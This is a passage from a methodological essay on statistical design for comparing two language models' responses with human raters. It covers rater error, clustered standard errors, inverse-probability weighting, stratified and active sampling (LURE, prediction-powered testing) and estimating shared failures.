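and the number of cases rises by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. With errors in 10% of cases, 65% becomes 62% and the study needs 134 discordant cases instead of 85.

Rater errors on prompts where the two verdicts should match strengthen the case for filtering. Suppose raters judge the full random sample and wrongly accept only one response on 2% of these prompts, favouring each model equally often. The apparent discordance rate rises from 4% to 5.9%, the split narrows to 60–40, and the study needs about 3,200 prompts instead of 2,125. A filter removes most of the prompts where verdicts should match before rating, so with imperfect raters it can increase statistical power as well as save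 labels.

A rater's errors can also be correlated across cases, because a strict rater will be strict about every case. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that a significant result requires more annotations when the analysis accounts for raters' behaviour across items. By one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Spreading the cases over more people limits the effect of any one rater's habits.

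An AI judge can replace some human labels if people check it on a sample, but it saves few labels when it often disagrees with people. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most about $1/(1-\rho^2)$. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds in simulations that the reduction is less than a factor of 1.25 when $\rho^2$ is under about 0.2. For a paired comparison, $\rho$ has to measure how well the judge predicts the difference between two responses, and that correlation may be low on mined prompts.

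The models' own randomness is another source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates it from real differences between prompts:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the models' true difference from prompt to prompt, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from sampling each model's answers, and $K$ is the number of answers per model. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing $K$ from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang likewise found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

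Averaging over several answers per prompt works well when a program scores them, but it is a poor use of human raters. If half the variance in the running example came from the models' randomness, judging five pairs of responses per prompt would cut the number of prompts from about 2,170 to 1,300 but raise the number of pairs to judge from about 2,170 to 6,500. It's better to use extra model samples for the divergence score and have people judge one pair per prompt.

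Near-identical prompts can do more damage than any of these. Suppose a search returns 17 groups of five almost identical prompts, and people give the same verdict throughout each group. A 55–30 split looks convincing ($p=0.007$), but it is really an 11–6 split between groups, which chance would produce a third of the time. For groups of $m$ prompts whose verdicts have correlation $r$, the study needs

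$$1+(m-1)r$$

times as many cases. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 85 cases become 255.

Miller's clustered standard error handles groups of unequal size. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score of +1, 0 or −1 for prompt $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all $n$ prompts, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The correction sums the deviations within each group before squaring them, so a group that always favours the same model increases the standard error. On real benchmarks, Miller found that the correction made standard errors for individual models' scores 1.1 to 3.05 times as large. The largest increase was on a reading test with many questions about each passage. If the standard error is three times as large, a study needs about nine times as many questions for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition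 Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for grouping by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. Researchers should treat a prompt's contrast set, or successive versions from a generator, the same way.

These corrections multiply. Take a rater error rate of 10%, pairs of similar prompts with a correlation of 0.5, and selected prompts of which 40% are discordant. The 85 judgements become

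$$85\times\frac{1}{0.8^2}\times1.5\times\frac{1}{0.4}\approx 500.$$

Judging random prompts with the same rate of error on discordant cases would take about 3,350, so the saving is between six- and sevenfold.

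## Estimating how often the models differ in ordinary use

Suppose raters judge 200 mined prompts and accept only one of the two responses on 80 of them, choosing the human-feedback model's response on 60 and the AI-feedback model's on 20. The search picked these prompts because the responses diverged, so both the 40% rate of difference and the three-to-one preference for the human-feedback model depend heavily on how it searched. Neither figure may hold for users in ordinary conversations.

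Mined cases show a real difference between the models if fresh responses still differ and null pairs don't show the same pattern. Together with their contrast sets, the cases also show what that difference looks like. But they can't establish how common it is or which model is better overall, because both also depend on the prompts that the search left out.

### Weighting each verdict by its chance of selection

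Survey researchers have the same problem when they deliberately interview extra people from a small group. They record each person's chance of selection and give more weight to people who had a low one. The same approach works for prompts. Suppose the pool has $N$ prompts, and prompt $i$ reaches the raters with probability $\pi_i$. Let $s_i$ be the prompt's score as before, with +1 favouring the human-feedback model and −1 the AI-feedback model. If $S$ is the set of prompts that people judge, the estimated gap between the models is

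$$\hat\delta=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A prompt with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten prompts. Replacing $s_i$ with $s_i^2$, which is 1 for every discordant case, gives an estimate of the discordance rate.

The estimate is unbiased because prompt $i$ contributes $s_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing the rest of the time, so its average contribution is

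$$\pi_i\times\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}=s_i.$$

Adding these up over the pool and dividing by $N$ gives the true gap. A poor divergence score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. However, the selection must not depend on the particular responses that raters see, which is another reason to sample new responses after selecting the prompts.

The argument fails if $\pi_i$ is zero for any prompt. If people judge only the 2,000 prompts with the highest scores, every other prompt adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its verdict would have been. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show that the estimate then falls short by exactly

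$$\frac1N\sum_{i\,\text{ignored}}s_i,$$

and no weighting can restore this because there are no verdicts to weight. A filter that misses some discordant prompts has the same problem.

The weights correct only for how researchers selected prompts from the pool, so a pool of benchmark prompts gives a rate for benchmarks. An estimate for ordinary use requires a pool drawn at random from ordinary use. In a random sample of prompts, someone who sends 500 a week has 500 times as much influence on the estimate as someone who sends one. To find out how many users encounter a difference, researchers should sample users first and then prompts from each.

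### A pool with two strata

The simplest design divides the pool into strata by divergence score and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 prompts have high scores. People judge 200 of these and 100 of the remaining 98,000. The results for the 200 are given at the start of this section. Among the other 100, people find one case where only the human-feedback model's response is acceptable.

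| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Prompts judged | 200 | 100 |
| Prompts that each verdict represents | 10 | 980 |
| Verdicts against the AI-feedback model | 60 | 1 |
| Verdicts for the AI-feedback model | 20 | 0 |
| Contribution to the gap (percentage points) | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The high-score stratum contributes $(60-20)/200\times2\%=0.4$ points, and the low-score stratum contributes $1/100\times98\%=0.98$ points. The estimated gap is 1.38 points, and a single verdict accounts for 71% of it. With a different draw of 100 prompts, the estimate could easily have been 0.4 points. A 95% confidence interval for one case in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the low-score stratum might contribute anywhere from almost nothing to 13 times as much as the high-score one.

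Judging more high-score prompts would barely improve this estimate. Even if all 100 low-score prompts had received matching verdicts, up to 3% of that stratum could still be discordant. To show that the stratum contributes less than 0.4 points, people would have to judge about 730 low-score prompts without finding a discordant case.

The most efficient split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a number of judgements proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. The standard deviation is 0.6 in the high-score stratum. In the low-score stratum, it is roughly the square root of the discordance rate, so it falls more slowly than the rate does. If 0.1% of low-score prompts are discordant, the rate is 400 times lower than in the high-score stratum, but the standard deviation is only 19 times lower. Because the low-score stratum is 49 times larger, it should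 still get most of the judgements.

| Discordance rate among low-score prompts | Best share of judgements for that stratum | Reduction in judgements compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 45% | 17-fold |
| 0.1% | 72% | 4.8-fold |
| 1% | 89% | 1.5-fold |

A search can find hundreds of good examples of disagreement and still save little work in estimating how often the models disagree. It saves more work when its score misses fewer disagreements.

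Researchers don't know the standard deviations in advance, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, describe a way to approximate them. To estimate a model's accuracy from few labelled answers, they had a smaller model answer every question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. They also used this variation to set how many labels each group received, adding a constant so that groups with very consistent answers still got some. Across four benchmarks, the method required 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling.

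That saving is modest partly because every question affects a single model's accuracy, whereas prompts with matching verdicts add nothing to the gap between two models. All four benchmarks also had answers that a program could check. The added constant is still worth copying. A researcher could set a minimum number of judgements on low-score prompts, then use a small pilot study to decide how to divide the rest.

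Careless verdicts in the low-score stratum can greatly distort the estimated discordance rate because each one represents 980 prompts. If raters wrongly accept only one of the two responses on 2% of these prompts, they add 1.96 points to the estimate, more than twice the 0.8 points from the high-score stratum. A second panel should therefore recheck the discordant low-score cases and a random sample of the low-score cases with matching verdicts. Rechecking only the discordant cases would correct false discordances but miss cases wrongly rated as matching.

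The null pair's discordance rate also needs to be estimated from the same pool, as a baseline for the matched pair's rate (about 1.8% in this example).

### Choosing a probability for each prompt

Researchers can also set selection probabilities for individual prompts. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the probabilities that make a test between two models most powerful. If $p(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in use and $\delta$ is the true gap, the best selection probability is

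$$q^*(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(s(x)-\delta)^2\mid x\big]},$$

where the expectation covers the verdicts that the prompt might receive. When the gap is small, the square root is close to the square root of the chance of a discordant verdict. Among equally common prompts, one with a 40% chance of discordance should be 20 times as likely to be selected as one with a 0.1% chance. Each verdict gets a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, and the weighted total is divided by the sum of the weights, which adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

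In tests on spam filtering and two numerical prediction tasks, this method needed 70–90% fewer labels than random sampling to identify the better of two models equally reliably. For classifiers, sampling only the items on which the models disagreed did almost as well. Skipping the other items is safe for classifiers because two identical labels are either both right or both wrong. But people can judge two language models' responses differently even when the responses are assigned the same code, as in the earlier case about dividing an estate, so prompts on which the models seem to agree still need some chance of being selected.

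Identifying the better of two models takes fewer labels than measuring how much better it is. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that labels whichever item should reveal most about which classifier is best. The method found the best classifier with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. However, because it picks items by a fixed rule rather than at random, the labels can't be weighted to estimate the gap between classifiers.

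Sawade and colleagues' method can draw the same prompt more than once. Farquhar and colleagues developed an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator) for sampling without repeats, which also lets researchers update the probabilities as verdicts come in. Suppose people judge $M$ prompts in total, and the $m$-th one was $r_m$ times as likely to be selected as it would have been under random sampling from the prompts that remained. The estimated gap is

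$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m s_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{1-r_m}{r_m}.$$

If prompts are selected purely at random, every weight $v_m$ is 1. In a large pool, a prompt ten times as likely to be selected as under random sampling gets a weight of about 0.1, and one a tenth as likely gets a weight of about 10.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a search for top scores valid by picking a prompt at random some fixed share of the time. That removes the bias but is very inefficient with a large pool. If one pick in ten is random and the pool has 100,000 prompts, the top-scoring picks get weights close to zero, because each represents almost nothing but itself, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the random tenth. Their other suggestion, turning the scores into probabilities, is better if it spreads the probability over thousands of prompts.

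The measured gains from LURE are inconsistent. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate language models that classified short texts, and the estimation error was 32% lower at the median than with random sampling. LURE performed poorly in one test on film reviews, apparently because of faulty labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the evaluated model did worst, 75% were mislabelled. When Liu and colleagues adapted LURE to models that write out full answers, neither of their two versions beat random sampling. They blame cases where the cheaper model that set the probabilities was confident but the evaluated model was not. Such cases are unlikely to be selected and therefore get a very large weight, like the single low-score verdict in the two-stratum example.

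*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, published in July 2026, combines LURE with cheap predictions. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, estimate one model's error, but the method carries over to a pair. An AI judge would give a verdict $\tilde s_i$ on every prompt in the pool, with average $\tilde\delta$. LURE's weights then apply to

$$s_i-\lambda(\tilde s_i-\tilde\delta)$$

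instead of $s_i$. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, even if the AI judge is poor. If the judge predicts human verdicts well, there is less variation left for a large weight to magnify. The method also adjusts the selection probabilities to favour prompts where this remaining variation is likely to be large.

The table shows the median squared error with 500 labels on a dataset about metabolic networks and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Errors are given as a percentage of the error from random sampling.

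| Method | Metabolic networks | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 100% | 100% |
| LURE | 3.4% | 190% |
| With predictions, $\lambda=0.5$ | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| With predictions, $\lambda=1$ | 1.0% | 13% |

On the photographs, LURE alone was worse than random sampling, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time. When LURE was combined with predictions, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

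These gains depend on accurate predictions, and human verdicts on language-model responses are harder to predict. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that AI preference labels matched human ones in 68% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. If wins were evenly split, the correlation would be 0.37. With random sampling, the best $\lambda$ would reduce the variance by about 13%, while $\lambda=1$ would increase it by 27%. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that $\lambda=1$ helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. An AI judge may be even less accurate on mined cases, so a small $\lambda$ seems sensible.

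Using AI verdicts instead of human ones would cost less but bias the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that raw AI judgements can rank models differently from human votes on Chatbot Arena. It reduces this bias by measuring the judge's error rates on a small set of human-labelled comparisons.

### Errors that both models share

Suppose a man asks for a letter to persuade his elderly aunt to sign her house over to him before she speaks to a solicitor, and both models write a warm, convincing one. The divergence score would be close to zero, so a search for disagreement would miss the prompt, even though most raters would probably find both responses unacceptable.

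Shared errors could easily outnumber discordant cases. In the earlier table of 10,000 invented verdicts, raters accepted neither response on 800 prompts and exactly one on 400. The human-feedback model failed on 940 prompts, including these 800, so a search that found every discordant case would still miss 85% of that model's failures. If the two models' errors were independent, they would have failed together on about 100 prompts.

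We should expect a matched pair's errors to overlap this much, because both models start from the same checkpoint and so have the same gaps in knowledge and many of the same habits. They also learn from labels on the same pairs of responses. If both responses to a request like the nephew's had helped him, neither set of labels could have taught a model to refuse. The labellers may also make the same mistakes, since AI labellers learn from human writing and usually from human preferences too. Matching the two models closely makes their differences easier to explain but shared errors more likely.

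The weighted estimates of the gap cannot reveal these errors, because a prompt on which both models fail scores zero. To find them, people need to judge a random sample of prompts on which the models agree. The low-score sample works for this if raters assess each response separately and can reject both. If they only picked the better response, the two letters to the aunt would look like an ordinary tie.

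If a share $p$ of agreed cases are shared failures, a random sample of $n$ cases contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound when none of the $n$ cases fails:

$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

The bound is about 3% for 100 clean cases, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. Even a 0.1% bound allows up to a thousand shared failures in a million agreed cases. These bounds assume raters notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 100 clean cases rises to about 3.7%. Raters will also miss errors they would make themselves, such as an outdated drug dose that sounds plausible, so experts should check part of the sample.

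Comparing both models with a third from another developer can uncover some shared errors at lower cost. If the third model refuses to write the nephew's letter, the prompt gets a high score and reaches the raters. This helps find examples of shared errors but doesn't bound how common they are. It would also miss any error that all three models make, which is a concern because Claude Sonnet's errors were strongly correlated with Gemini's in the safety study described earlier.

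### Prompts that a generator wrote

Inverse-probability weighting requires the probability of selecting a prompt and how often that prompt occurs in ordinary use. Researchers know neither for a prompt that a generator wrote freely. The generator may have revised it several times to raise its score, and perhaps no user has ever sent anything like it. If 420 of 600 generated prompts are discordant, the 70% rate describes that generator and its instructions. Generating more prompts would make the figure more precise but no more relevant to users. Checking that the prompts are realistic doesn't help either, because a realistic situation can still be rare.

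A sample of real prompts can supply part of the missing information. Suppose the generator finds that the models disagree about requests to hide a painful truth from a bereaved person. The researchers define this kind of request in advance, then have a language model flag possible examples among 100,000 randomly chosen real prompts. People check the flagged prompts and confirm 25, or 0.025% of the sample. Both models answer those 25 prompts, and raters find five discordant. Such requests therefore contribute about 0.005 percentage points to the overall discordance rate. Applying the 70% rate from the generated prompts would have given 0.0175 points, 3.5 times as much, because the generator kept only versions that made the models' answers differ.

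That estimate is rough. With five discordant cases out of 25, the true rate could be from 7% to 41%. The language model may also have missed examples, so people need to check some of the prompts it didn't flag. If they checked 1,000 of those and found one example, that would imply about 100 missed examples in the whole sample, four times as many as the researchers had found.

If the sample contains no such requests, they make up less than about 0.003% of use by the 3/n bound. The bound doesn't show how often the models would differ on them. A researcher can report that the disagreement exists and that the situation is rare, but can't estimate how many users it affects.

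Past conversations are also an imperfect guide to future ones. People may stop making a kind of request once they learn that an assistant refuses it, and a new prompt can become common after someone posts it online. Researchers outside AI companies often have to rely on conversations that users agreed to share, which probably leave out many private requests, such as those about illness, death and family conflict. A matched pair seems especially likely to disagree on these private requests.
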